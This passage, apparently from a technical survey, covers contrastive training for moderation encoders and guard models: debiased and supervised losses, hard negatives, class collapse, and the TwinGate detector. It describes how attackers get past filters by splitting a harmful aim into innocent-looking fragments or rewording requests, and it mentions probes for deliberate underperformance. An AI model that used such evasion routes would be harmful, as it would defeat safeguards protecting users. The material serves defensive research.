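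At a low temperature this averaging becomes very noisy. With τ = 0.1, P is 2,981 and the correction subtracts about 60. If the batch contains at most one false negative, A is at most 31, so G drops to its floor, the loss is almost zero, and the anchor contributes almost nothing to training. At q = 0.02 this would happen to about 40% of anchors. Chuang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 in their SimCLR experiments, ten times the best value for SimCSE, so the correction may not work as well at the temperatures that suit text.

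The debiased loss helped more with images than with text. It raised SimCLR's accuracy by 4.26% on STL10, a collection of small photographs. The text experiments used neighbouring sentences from books as positive pairs and compared the embeddings on six classification tasks. The debiased loss did better on four. Accuracy rose from 81.3% to 82.9% on product reviews and from 73.6% to 74.7% on recognising paraphrases. It fell from 89.8% to 89.1% on classifying question type, the task closest to intent.

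The method also needs a value for q, which developers have to estimate or tune. Using a single value assumes that all intents are about equally common. In moderation, a single value would make the correction too weak for common intents and too strong for rare ones. *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models* (2023) lets the value vary by class.

### Why random negatives teach little

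Most in-batch negatives are genuine but too easy. An encoder that recognises only topics can separate "How do I bake bread?" from "When does the last train leave?", and once it has done so, further pairs of this sort add little. What the encoder learns depends on whether the two texts share vocabulary and whether they share an intent. The table compares four texts with the anchor "How do I bake bread?":

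| Text | Vocabulary | Intent | What the encoder can learn from the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bread: how do I bake it?" | same | same | Little, because counting shared words already matches the two |
| "What's the way to make a loaf?" | different | same | To ignore the choice of words |
| "How do I freeze bread after I bake it?" | same | different | To notice what the text asks for |
| "When does the last train leave?" | different | different | Little beyond the topic |

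An encoder that only counted shared words would get the first and last rows right and the middle two wrong, so training has to include both middle rows. With paraphrases alone, the encoder could group texts by topic, and a filter built on it would then flag harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

The third row is a hard negative. In *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020) propose choosing negatives that have a different label from the anchor but that the current encoder places close to it. Their method draws negatives with probability proportional to exp(β · sim/τ), where a larger β favours close negatives more strongly. It corrects for false negatives in the same way as the debiased loss, and reduces to that loss when β = 0.

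In practice, the method keeps the batch unchanged and reweights the terms in the sum. For two negatives with similarities of 0.6 and 0.1 at τ = 0.5, the closer one counts 2.7 times as much as the other at β = 0, 7.4 times at β = 1, and 20 times at β = 2. Robinson and colleagues report better performance on later tasks with images, graphs and text.

They also proved that the best possible encoder gives all texts of a class the same vector when β grows without limit and every negative really has a different label. It then arranges the classes to maximise the average squared distance from each class to its nearest neighbour. This arrangement is much closer to the separation condition than uniformity is.

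Reweighting can only use look-alikes that are already in the batch. If a training set contains no harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, developers have to write or generate them, because changing β cannot add them. Qwen3Guard's pairs with similar wording and opposite labels serve this purpose, as do the human-written contradictions in SimCSE.

### Probes that respond to vocabulary

Most evidence that detectors depend on vocabulary comes from linear probes, which are linear classifiers applied to a language model's internal vectors. The abstract of *The Illusion of Intent*, on the ICML website, reports that removing the words that best predicted the label reduced the probes' ROC-AUC from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several language models.

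A value that low means that the harmless prompt scored above the harmful one in more than 90% of pairings, so reversing the probes' verdicts would give a good detector. Probes that had lost all information would have a value near 0.5. Something in the remaining text still distinguished the two groups, but the probes applied it in reverse.

This can happen when a strong cue hides a weak one that points in the wrong direction. For example, a probe for baking questions might give "bread" a weight of +5 and "how" a weight of −1. Every baking question contains both words, half of the other questions contain "how", and none of them contains "bread". Baking questions score 4 and the others score 0 or −1, so the ROC-AUC is 1. Without the word "bread", baking questions score −1, and the ROC-AUC is 0.25. Another possible cause is the deletion itself, if it removes more words from harmful prompts than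 from harmless ones and leaves the harmful prompts shorter or less grammatical. The fall therefore supports the claim that the probes relied on those words, but its size doesn't measure how much the language models represent intent.

Other studies found weaker versions of the same dependence. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), Wang, Wei and colleagues traced the poor performance of such probes on new kinds of data to instructional patterns and trigger words. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for other behaviours, including sycophancy and deliberate underperformance, and found that removing the textual evidence lowered the ROC-AUC by 8 to 38 points. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests "only partly" use anything beyond the words. The probes clearly beat a word-based classifier on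 prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but they lost much of that advantage on an independent set, where they also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful.

These results suggest a risk for contrastively trained encoders but don't show that they share the probes' weakness. Training a probe picks one direction through the language model's vectors without changing them, so a bad direction doesn't show that the vectors lack information about intent. Contrastive training changes the vectors and could make intent easier to read from them. But any feature that helps match a request with its paraphrase lowers the InfoNCE loss. If the paraphrases keep the request's key nouns and the negatives lack them, the encoder can rely on those nouns alone and develop this weakness too. Whether it does depends on the training pairs, and developers can check by testing the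 encoder on pairs that share vocabulary but differ in intent.

*The Illusion of Intent* uses such pairs both to test probes and to train them. Its method, Contrastive Intent Probing, trains on pairs of benign and malicious prompts so that shared words can't predict the label. The abstract reports that this makes probes substantially more robust on same-vocabulary pairs than ordinary probes, but it describes the evidence as a preliminary pilot study. The gain is also on the kind of pair the method targets, so it is little evidence of how well the method handles paraphrases with new vocabulary, which an intent-invariant embedding must handle too.

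### The triplet loss and mined negatives

The triplet loss uses one positive and one negative for each anchor:

ℓ = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

where d is a distance, a the anchor, p the positive, n the negative, and m a margin. The loss is zero once the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive by at least m. Let d be 1 minus the cosine similarity and m = 0.3. A partner with a similarity of 0.8 is at distance 0.2. A negative with a similarity of 0.6 is at distance 0.4, so the loss is 0.1 and training continues to separate them. A negative with a similarity of 0.1 is at distance 0.9, and the loss is zero. Easy negatives therefore contribute nothing at all, and the method depends on finding hard ones.

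Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, use this loss to change the language model being protected instead of building a filter. They compare the internal vectors of the model during training with those of a frozen copy of the original. The loss combines three parts:

- For harmful examples, a triplet loss pulls each new vector toward the average of the new harmful vectors and pushes it away from the vector that the original model gave the same example.
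- For benign examples, a triplet loss keeps each new vector close to its original and pushes it away from the harmful average.
- A third term penalises changes in the model's output probabilities on benign prompts.

The model is meant to behave normally on benign prompts and fail to produce a usable answer to harmful ones. Training used 10,000 benign and 10,000 harmful examples.

The mining step addresses a shortage of informative harmful vectors. When a model already refuses plain harmful requests, its internal vectors for those requests contain little information about how it behaves when it complies. Simko and colleagues therefore insert a small trainable module between two layers during training, which alters the internal vectors so that the model complies. The resulting vectors are hard negatives because they belong to harmful content but resemble benign vectors. They made up 30% of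 the harmful vectors used in training.

The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, in percentages. The first two columns show the success rate of attacks that directly manipulate the model's input vectors, as judged by the classifiers StrongREJECT and HarmBench. The third shows the success rate of REINFORCE-GCG, an automated text-based attack, as judged by HarmBench. The last shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Circuit breakers and RepBend are earlier defences that also retrain internal vectors.

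| Model | Vector attack (StrongREJECT) | Vector attack (HarmBench) | Text attack | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.2 | 100.0 | 52.5 | 75.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 29.3 | 90.2 | 13.8 | 75.4 |
| RepBend | 39.0 | 73.2 | 11.3 | 49.1 |
| Triplet loss | 12.2 | 65.9 | 0.0 | 74.3 |
| Triplet loss with mining | 4.9 | 75.6 | 3.8 | 74.9 |

The paper's headline claims are reductions from 29% to 5% and from 14% to 0%, both relative to circuit breakers rather than the undefended model. The first comes from the version of the new method with mining, and the second from the version without it.

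The triplet loss clearly helped this model, but the evidence for the mining step is weak. The vector attacks covered only 41 harmful behaviours, so the drop from 12.2% to 4.9% is a difference of three behaviours. When scored with the HarmBench classifier, mining made the model more vulnerable to these attacks, and the model also did slightly worse against the text attack with mining. Simko and colleagues explain that HarmBench tends to score a response by its opening words even if the rest is incoherent, which is a reason to give StrongREJECT more weight. On a second model, Mistral 7B, the triplet loss without mining still left an attack success rate of 34.1% when scored with StrongREJECT, compared with 41.5% for circuit breakers.

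They also tested the defences on harmful requests altered with random capitals or translated into five languages. For each harmful behaviour, they divided the distance a defence moved each variant's vector by the distance it moved the original's, and kept the lowest ratio. Using cosine distance, these ratios averaged 0.49 for circuit breakers, 0.66 for the triplet loss and 0.70 with mining. A ratio of 1 would mean that the defence affected the variant as much as the original, so all three had less effect on these variants.

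The defence had little effect on ordinary ability. Accuracy on MMLU stayed within half a point of the original 63.7%, while RepBend lost 3.5 points on MMLU and a third of its accuracy on GSM8K. But none of these benchmarks measures how the model handles harmless questions that sound harmful, which a defence that separates harmful from benign vectors is most likely to get wrong. Simko and colleagues acknowledge that their models may answer incoherently if they mistake a benign input for a harmful one.

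The method uses the coarsest grouping, pulling all harmful vectors toward one average regardless of what each request is for, so an encoder trained this way would not be intent-invariant in the sense used here. The study is evidence that contrastive losses can change a language model's vectors without much loss of ability, but it doesn't test whether mined negatives help a text encoder recognise rewordings.

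### When look-alikes displace real paraphrases

The texts closest to an anchor are the most useful negatives, but also the most likely to share its intent. Robinson and colleagues describe this as the central trade-off of their method, since the correction for false negatives is only approximate and its errors matter more as β rises. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 training requests share the anchor's intent. A randomly chosen negative then has a 0.2% chance of being false. If the encoder places 15 of those 20 among the anchor's 50 nearest neighbours, a negative drawn from those 50 has a 30% chance. Mining negatives by similarity alone therefore becomes riskier as the encoder improves. A perfect encoder would rank all 20 first, and using the nearest texts as negatives would train it to push them away from the anchor.

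Generated look-alikes can also be false negatives if the generator fails to change the intent. If a developer adds four look-alikes to each anchor and 10% of them keep its intent, each anchor gets an average of 0.4 false negatives. With 100,000 equally common intents, the 510 in-batch negatives from a batch of 256 would contain only about 0.005. The mislabelled look-alikes would then outnumber the in-batch false negatives by about 80 to 1, and because they resemble the anchor so closely, they would also receive most of the force that pushes negatives away from it.

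Correctly labelled look-alikes can also mislead the encoder if they greatly outnumber the paraphrases. A look-alike and a paraphrase may each differ from the anchor by only a word or two, so an encoder trained mostly on look-alikes can learn to treat every small change as a change of intent. It can also learn a cue that the look-alikes share. If most of the negatives for baking questions ask about the history of bread, the encoder may push away "How do I bake a loaf with a long history, like sourdough?", even though a full answer would contain a recipe.

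False negatives in the training pairs cause a moderation encoder to place real paraphrases of harmful requests outside the cluster of known ones. A filter that compares new requests with stored cases or class averages then misses more of the rewordings that the training was meant to cover. Training still needs harmless look-alikes as negatives, because without them false alarms on similar but harmless requests would quickly outnumber real detections in live traffic.

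Semi-hard negatives, from work on the triplet loss, offer a partial compromise. Robinson and colleagues note that earlier researchers proposed them after finding some negatives too hard to be useful. They are farther from the anchor than its partner but still within the margin, so in the example with a partner at distance 0.2 and a margin of 0.3, they lie between 0.2 and 0.5. The rule drops the nearest texts, where false negatives are concentrated. But it also drops the encoder's mistakes that most need correcting, such as placing "How do I stop dough from rising?" closer to "How do I get dough to rise?" than the true partner is.

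Checking intent is therefore safer than relying on distance. A look-alike is a valid negative only if a full answer to it would not also answer the anchor, which is the reverse of the test for positive pairs. Developers can leave doubtful pairs out of the loss, which loses only one comparison, whereas a wrong label trains the encoder in the wrong direction. They can also set aside human-checked paraphrases of harmful requests and measure their similarity to the originals before and after adding look-alikes. If the similarity falls, the negatives are pushing away paraphrases that the filter needs to catch.

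## Supervised contrastive losses and the choice of which requests belong together

If developers know which training requests share an intent, they can turn false negative pairs into positive pairs. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, extended the SimCLR loss in this way. Their supervised contrastive loss treats all examples with the same label as positives for one another. For an anchor i it is

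ℓ(i) = −(1/|P(i)|) Σₚ log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₚ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

P(i) is the set of other views in the batch with the anchor's label, and |P(i)| is its size. The sum over p covers this set, and the sum over k covers every view except i. The rest of the training follows SimCLR. If every request has its own label, P(i) contains only the anchor's partner, and the loss is ordinary InfoNCE.

### What correct labels change

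Let pₖ again be the probability that the loss assigns to candidate k. The loss pushes each negative away with force pₖ/τ, as before, and pulls each positive closer with force (1/|P(i)| − pₖ)/τ.

In an earlier example, an anchor had 100 negatives, two of which shared its intent and had the same similarity to it as its partner, 0.8. At τ = 0.5, InfoNCE pulls the partner with a force of 1.91 and pushes each false negative away with a force of 0.09. If the labels record intent, all three texts are positives, and the supervised loss pulls each with a force of 0.58. The net pull on the three texts is 1.74 under either loss. The labels matter more at τ = 0.1, where InfoNCE pushes each false negative away with a force of 3.3, while the supervised loss still pulls it slightly closer.

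Khosla and colleagues also tested a version of the loss that averages over the positives inside the logarithm. It reached 67.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78.7% for the version above, which averages outside the logarithm. According to the gradients they derive, the inside version attracts positives in proportion to exp(sim/τ). If one positive has a similarity of 0.8 and another 0.2, then at τ = 0.1 the nearer one gets 99.8% of the attraction, while the outside version gives each half. This is a strong reason to prefer the outside version for moderation, since the rewordings that a filter misses are the ones far from the original.

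The better version improved slightly on ordinary cross-entropy training with labels, which reached 78.2% accuracy on ImageNet. SimCLR, which uses no labels, reached 70.2%. The supervised contrastive network also made slightly fewer errors on blurred or otherwise corrupted images. All of these experiments used images, so they provide little evidence about reworded text.

Wrong labels can leave requests with the same intent as false negative pairs. They can also create false positive pairs by giving requests with different intents the same label, which InfoNCE without labels would not do. One wrong label affects many pairs. If one request in a group of 20 is mislabelled, 5% of the texts are wrong, but 19 of the 190 pairs, or 10%, pull different intents together. *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Graf, Hofer and colleagues, 2021) found that this dependence on pairs makes random labels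 hard to memorise. The training time needed to fit the labels rose faster than in proportion to the share randomised, while with cross-entropy it rose roughly in proportion. This may protect against scattered mistakes, but not against a systematic one, such as an annotator who always files questions about freezing bread under baking.

### Three ways to label the same requests

The loss can be computed with any labels, so developers have to choose how finely the labels divide requests. The table shows labels for eight texts, using the imaginary filter that must flag cooking instructions.

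| Text | By request | By kind | By verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I bake bread?" | bake bread | baking | flag |
| "What's the way to make a loaf?" | bake bread | baking | flag |
| "How long do scones need in the oven?" | bake scones | baking | flag |
| "How do I fry an egg?" | fry an egg | frying | flag |
| "Best method for an egg in a pan" | fry an egg | frying | flag |
| "Who invented sliced bread?" | history of bread | harmless | pass |
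| "When does the last train leave?" | last train | harmless | pass |
| "What time is the final train?" | last train | harmless | pass |

The eight texts form 28 pairs. Labelling by request makes 3 of them positive, labelling by kind 7, and labelling by verdict 13. Only 3 of those 13 share an intent. The other 10 train the encoder to ignore the difference between, for example, baking bread and frying an egg.

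Coarse labels are easy to obtain, since most moderation datasets already record a verdict and many record a kind of harm. They also give each anchor many positives. Labeling by request requires someone to find the entries that share an intent. A training set of 100,000 requests has about 5 billion pairs, too many to check by hand, so a model would first have to select likely matches, and it could miss those with the most unusual wording. A missed match does limited damage, however, because the pair remains a false negative, as it would without labels.

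### Class collapse

Graf and colleagues proved that if training reaches the lowest possible supervised contrastive loss, all members of a class get the same vector. This is called class collapse. The theorem assumes that classes are equally common, vectors have a fixed length, and the encoder can produce any arrangement of vectors. It also assumes that the number of classes exceeds the number of entries in a vector by at most one.

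Intuitively, the gradient pulls a positive closer to the anchor if its probability is below 1/|P(i)| and pushes it away if it is above, which evens out the anchor's similarities to its positives. Raising all of these similarities together also lowers the loss. They can't exceed 1, and they all reach 1 only if every member of the class has the same vector.

The theorem also implies that the class vectors form a regular simplex, so they sum to zero and every pair has the same cosine similarity, −1/(K − 1). With three classes, the vectors are 120 degrees apart. With two, the similarity is −1, so the encoder maps every flagged request to one point and every other request to the opposite point. The vector then doesn't record which harm the user asked for, so a change of policy would mean retraining the encoder.

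The restriction on K limits how far the theorem applies to labelling by request, because an encoder with 384 numbers per vector has room for a simplex of at most 385 classes, and a moderation dataset can contain thousands of intents. But whether collapse is useful or harmful depends on the label. When each request is its own class, collapse is useful because it would give all wordings of a request the same vector, as an intent-invariant embedding should.

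Switching to cross-entropy doesn't avoid this collapse. Graf and colleagues proved that cross-entropy has the same optimum as the supervised contrastive loss if the vectors' lengths are bounded, although the contrastive loss brought networks closer to that optimum in their experiments. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves the same collapse for a variant of the supervised contrastive loss that keeps only the negatives in the denominator.

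#### What collapse costs in practice

Real encoders don't collapse completely. In *Perfectly Balanced*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small photographs labelled only as animals or vehicles. They then froze each network and fitted a linear classifier to recognise the ten original classes, such as cats and trucks. Accuracy was 51.8% after supervised contrastive training and 77.6% after InfoNCE without any labels. Complete collapse would leave only two vectors and limit accuracy to 20%, so the supervised network had lost much, but not all, of the finer information. On another collection, with 20 coarse classes and 100 fine ones, the gap was much smaller, with accuracies of 56.1% and 60.5%. Fewer coarse classes make collapse easier, according to Chen, Fu and colleagues, and a harmful/harmless label has only two, the fewest possible.

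They repair the loss by adding a second term:

L = (1 − α) L_supervised + α L_within

L_within is an InfoNCE loss computed within each class. It pulls an example toward its own altered version and pushes it away from the other members of its class. On the animals and vehicles, this raised accuracy from 51.8% to 77.1%. If α is too small, the classes still collapse, and if it is too large, the members spread over the whole sphere and the classes mix. The added term has another drawback for a moderation encoder trained on verdicts. Two separately collected wordings of one harmful request belong to the same class, so they become a false negative pair again.

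Developers may also be able to reduce collapse without changing the loss. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) reports that accuracy on the finer classes first rises during training and then falls, so stopping early could preserve some of the distinctions between them. *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* (2024) shows that a layer before the projection head can keep finer distinctions that the head's output loses. Discarding the head therefore helps preserve these distinctions, but it also removes the layer where invariance to wording is strongest. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) derives training settings under which the members of a class keep some variance. Using finer labels is a more direct remedy. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive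 Prototype Structures* starts from binary labels and evaluates an optional stage that refines subclusters of harmful prompts.

### Whether harmless requests should form a cluster

Finer labels for harmful requests do not settle what to do with the harmless ones. In the table, labelling by kind puts the question about sliced bread in the same class as the two about trains, so the loss pulls the three together although they share only their harmlessness. This moves the sliced-bread question away from the baking questions, which should reduce false alarms on it, but a harmless question on a new topic may still be embedded anywhere.

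A single harmless class also causes trouble if it is much larger than the others. Mildenberger, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *A Tale of Two Classes*, trained image networks on two classes of unequal size. When the rarer class made up 1% or 5% of the training images, later accuracy on a balanced test was 50 to 60%, where guessing gives 50%. After training on equal classes, it was over 90%. The networks trained on unequal classes had placed nearly all images from both classes in one small region. In a batch with 253 harmless requests and 3 harmful ones, a harmless anchor has 252 other harmless requests to move toward and 3 harmful ones to move away from, so attraction dominates. The usual alignment figure doesn't reveal this failure because it measures only whether partners are close together, and they are.

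Mildenberger and colleagues' simplest remedy uses labels only for the rarer class. The loss pulls together the embeddings of all examples in that class, but pulls each example of the common class only toward its own altered version. Their two remedies improved accuracy by up to 35% over the standard supervised contrastive loss. In moderation, the simplest remedy would group harmful requests by label and train on harmless ones as in SimCLR. Developers can also balance the training set, but the standard loss would still pull harmless requests together as if being harmless made them similar.

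### TwinGate

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and gives harmless requests no positives at all. It detects a harmful aim that someone has split into innocent-looking questions. Suppose, for example, that a filter must prevent people from learning to bake bread. Someone could ask what yeast does in warm water, why dough becomes elastic when kneaded, and at what temperature a crust browns. Each answer is general knowledge, but together they come close to a recipe. TwinGate has to connect such questions without information about who sent them, among many unrelated requests from other people.

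These fragments are not rewordings of one another, so the system groups texts by shared purpose, which is broader than intent as used so far. Since a fragment's text doesn't contain its purpose, the encoder can only learn which fragments tend to serve the same purpose.

#### The asymmetric loss

For a malicious anchor i, the loss is the supervised contrastive loss given above, where P(i) contains the other texts in the batch that belong to the same malicious intent. The difference lies in the choice of anchors:

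L = (1/M) Σ ℓ(i), summed over the M malicious texts in the batch

Harmless texts serve only as negatives, so they appear only in the denominator of ℓ(i). Each malicious intent therefore forms its own cluster, and the loss pushes harmless texts away from all the clusters.

The loss that Sun and colleagues describe contains no term that compares two harmless texts, so an encoder could move all of them to one distant point without raising it. The loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the representation of harmless traffic stays "structurally intact", although they say it does. If the harmless texts stay spread out, the reason must be the language encoder's pretraining or the course of the optimisation.

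Two fragments of the same request may have almost nothing in common, so it is difficult to pull them together directly. Sun and colleagues therefore add the original request to the training set with the same label as its fragments. They call it an anchor, meaning a fixed reference point. Each fragment is usually more similar to the whole request than to the other fragments, and two vectors that are both close to a third can't be far apart. If both fragments have a similarity of 0.9 to the original, an angle of about 26 degrees, they are at most 52 degrees apart and have a similarity of at least 0.62 to each other.

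Every training batch contains fragments of at least two malicious intents as well as harmless requests. With only one malicious intent in each batch, the encoder could put all malicious texts in a single cluster without penalty. Sun and colleagues also remove training texts that a pretrained encoder embeds almost identically. Otherwise, nearly identical fragments of two different intents would become negatives for each other, and training would push them apart. Removing these texts improved the trade-off between recall and false alarms.

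#### The decision rule and the second encoder

TwinGate uses two encoders, one trained with the asymmetric loss and a pretrained one whose weights stay frozen. It stores both vectors of every earlier query along with the verdict, and handles a new query in three steps:

1. The frozen encoder's vector is compared with all the stored ones. If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, the system repeats the verdict on that earlier query.
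2. Otherwise, the system compares the trained encoder's vector with the stored ones. If the highest similarity exceeds a second threshold, it blocks the query.
3. If neither threshold applies, the query passes.

The second step searches all earlier queries, including harmless ones, and blocks a new query solely because it is close to one of them. Without the frozen encoder, it would block the second person to ask when the last train leaves, because the two questions have the same vector. The frozen encoder detects the repeat and lets it through. Removing this encoder made the results clearly worse even on test data without repeated requests, and ordinary traffic contains many repeats. The first step can also spread mistakes, because once a question is wrongly blocked, close repeats of it are blocked too.

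Under this rule, the encoder can be invariant to rewording only for malicious requests. If the trained encoder gave "When does the last train leave?" and "What time is the final train?" almost the same vector, the second question would pass only if the frozen encoder also gave the two similar enough vectors. A fully intent-invariant encoder would therefore cause false alarms on reworded harmless requests. If the detector instead uses a library of labelled cases, a harmless neighbour is evidence that the new request is harmless, so grouping harmless requests by what they ask for would help. Neither rule benefits from putting all harmless requests in one cluster.

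#### Data, recall and false alarms

The dataset contains 8,681 malicious intents, 250,625 harmless intents and 603,842 unrelated harmless queries. Three language models split both the malicious and the harmless intents into fragments, so that the style of a particular model wouldn't reveal the label. All fragments of an intent went into the same set, with 80% of the intents for training and 10% each for validation and testing, so that the test would measure performance on intents absent from training. Some test intents may still be rewordings of training intents, because the intents come from four safety benchmarks and the researchers removed duplicates by matching strings, which they note misses equivalent texts with different wording.

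On a test stream with one set of fragments per intent and none of the original requests, TwinGate had a recall of 0.77 at a false positive rate below 0.2%. The table shows the effect of requiring more than one close earlier query before the system blocks.

| Close earlier queries required | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Average position of the first blocked fragment | 2.65 | 3.40 | 4.11 |

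Recall is looser here because Sun and colleagues count an intent as caught if the system blocks any one of its fragments. Suppose an intent has five fragments. The first always passes because there is nothing to compare it with, and the system catches each of the other four independently with 31% probability. It would then catch 77% of such intents while missing most of their fragments. On average, the language model had answered 1.65 fragments before the first block, and the measure doesn't record whether those answers, or answers to later fragments that passed, were enough to fulfill the intent.

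The low false positive rate was measured on favourable traffic. The harmless requests come from general instruction datasets, and the researchers excluded any that a guard model flagged. The remaining requests probably include few harmless questions on sensitive subjects, which are the most likely to resemble a fragment. A filter's false positive rate can be many times higher on such questions, as the earlier chemistry figures showed. Even a rate of 0.2% would mean about 12,000 false alarms an hour at TwinGate's top speed of roughly 1,700 requests a second.

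TwinGate did better than the three defences in the comparison. Llama Guard 3 and a model fine-tuned to recognise intent had much lower recall at the same false positive rate. This is unsurprising, because both classify one request at a time and the test fragments had been selected because they look safe individually. A monitor that processes a window of recent requests came closer to TwinGate's recall, but it flagged more than 10% of harmless requests.

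#### Which parts of the training matter

Sun and colleagues retrained TwinGate with a symmetric loss, and its trade-off between recall and false alarms became far worse. They conclude that the loss must be asymmetric. This is convincing for TwinGate, but part of the effect probably comes from its decision rule. A symmetric loss also pulls together the fragments of each harmless intent, and TwinGate then tends to block ordinary users who ask several questions about one task. A symmetric loss might still work with a rule that uses the labels of neighbouring texts.

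Training without the original requests also gave a substantially worse curve, which supports the argument that those requests connect dissimilar fragments. A larger pretrained encoder without contrastive training did much worse still, so ordinary semantic similarity evidently can't link such fragments.

To test generalisation, the researchers removed all fragments written by one of the three models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the training data and tested only on that model's fragments. Performance fell only slightly, which shows that the encoder had not merely memorised one model's patterns. But the training data still contained fragments from Qwen3-32B, a model of the same family, and the same software directed how all three models split malicious intents. Fragments written by people, or by an unrelated model with a different procedure, could differ much more from the training data.

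#### Outcomes under attack

In live tests with an automated attacker, TwinGate cut the attack's success rate from about 99% without a defence to about 9%. The rate rose to about 16% when the attacker also reworded the fragments, and peaked at 18% for an attacker with access to the encoder's weights. More attempts did not meaningfully raise these rates. Rewording nearly doubled the success rate, so the encoder is not invariant to it, but most reworded attacks still failed.

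The 9% is lower than expected from the test recall of 0.77. Sun and colleagues explain that the automated attacker made many failed attempts and the system stored them all, so it had more texts to compare with later fragments. The figure therefore depends partly on this attacker's behavior and is not an estimate for attackers in general.

The paper also derives two theoretical limits on attackers. The first limits how many fragments can serve one aim while their vectors stay far enough apart to avoid the second threshold. The number is at most (2R/r)^d, where r is the smallest permitted angle between two fragments, R is the angular radius of the region that serves the aim, and d is the region's dimension. This limit is loose, since it allows 1,024 fragments when R = r and d = 10.

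The second limit assumes that each earlier fragment rules out a share γ of the usable wordings, and that these exclusions are nearly independent. A share of (1 − γ)^(i−1) then remains for the i-th fragment, so the expected number of random tries grows exponentially with i. With γ = 0.5, the sixth fragment would take 32 tries on average. But the training places fragments that serve the same aim close together, so the wordings they rule out probably overlap. If all five earlier fragments ruled out the same half, the sixth would take only two tries on average. The exponential growth therefore depends on the independence assumption, and the measured attack rates are better evidence of TwinGate's robustness than the theorem.

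## Alternatives that make the verdict or the response consistent

Contrastive training makes embeddings consistent and relies on a classifier to turn similar embeddings into similar verdicts. Developers can also directly train a guard model to give every wording of a text the same score, or train the language model to answer a disguised request as it answers the plain one.

### Similar vectors, similar scores and similar replies

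Similar embeddings lead to similar scores only if the classifier's output changes slowly across the embedding space. For logistic regression with weight vector w, the probabilities of harm for two wordings with embeddings u and v satisfy

|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖u − v‖ / 4

This follows from the earlier limit on the classifier's score z, because each unit of z changes the probability by at most a quarter. For the earlier pair of baking questions, with a similarity of 0.96, the probabilities can differ by up to 0.35 if w has length 5, but by only up to 0.07 if it has length 1. However, a classifier with such small weights can't be confident about anything, since its probabilities all lie between 0.27 and 0.73 when embeddings have length 1 and there is no constant term.

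But similar scores don't require similar vectors. Suppose w = (5, 0), "How do I bake bread?" has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), and "How do I fry an egg?" has (0.6, −0.8). Both get z = 3 and a probability of 0.95, although their cosine similarity is −0.28. The score doesn't depend on directions perpendicular to w, so the embeddings of two wordings can differ in those directions without changing the verdict. Training for consistent scores therefore constrains the network less, but it only makes the classifier that produces those scores more robust to rewording.

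A model could reply consistently to harmful requests by giving them all the same refusal, since any refusal will do. But a harmless request needs an answer with the right content, which depends on many more details of the request than a verdict does.

### Training a guard on sets of paraphrases

In their 2025 workshop paper *When Meaning Doesn’t Matter*, Pinneri and Louizos found that guard models often give significantly different scores to responses that mean the same thing. In November 2025, they followed up with a label-free training method for response moderation. Its scores are probabilities that a response is safe, so a low score indicates harm.

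The method takes a response and n paraphrases of it, computes the guard's scores p₁ to pₙ, and derives a common target p̂ from them. The loss is the average distance from that target:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂|

Using the mean or the median as the target lowered the guards' accuracy. The mean pushed scores upward, toward "safe", and for some guards no text was left with a confidently unsafe score. This is probably because unsafe verdicts are much less stable than safe ones. Paraphrases of a text that the guard considers unsafe often score much higher than the original, while paraphrases of a safe text mostly stay safe. Averaging therefore raises the low scores a lot and barely lowers the high ones.

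Their remedy is a target that depends on the skew of the scores, measured after converting them to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). If a few paraphrases score unusually high, the target is the 25th percentile. If a few score unusually low, it is the 75th, and if the scores are roughly symmetric, it is the 40th. Two invented sets of five scores show the effect:

| Safety scores | Mean | Median | Skew-aware target |
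|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

In the upper row, the guard classifies most versions as unsafe, and the new target is also unsafe, while the mean falls on the safe side. In the lower row, the new target is safe and the mean is unsafe. If that text is harmful and the guard misclassified three of its five versions as safe, training would teach it to pass the other two as well. Because the new target follows the majority of the guard's own verdicts, it can correct an error on a minority of versions but reinforces an error on most of them.

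#### How often verdicts flipped

The researchers tested two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. Qwen1.5-4B, a small language model, generated the responses and their paraphrases and checked whether each paraphrase kept the original meaning. The check was imperfect. For example, it accepted "Prevent any unauthorized access" as a paraphrase of "Don't let anyone in", although the paraphrase would let authorized people in.

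Before training, the guards were much less consistent on texts they scored as unsafe or ambiguous than on texts they scored as confidently safe. The label flip rate is the share of texts for which at least one paraphrase changes the label. It was 36% to 75% for texts with a confidently unsafe score (up to 0.25), 24% to 83% for texts in the ambiguous middle, and below 1% for texts with a confidently safe score (0.75 or more). The rates for confidently unsafe texts seem to be based on few examples, since values such as 60.00% and 35.71% correspond to 3 out of 5 and 5 out of 14. The rate also rises with the number of paraphrases. If each of ten paraphrases had an independent 10% chance of changing the label, 65% of texts would count as flipped.

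Even harmless stock phrases caused large changes in score. Among human-written refusals, Llama Guard 3 8B's score for "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?" differed from its score for a standard refusal by up to 0.98, depending on the preceding prompt.

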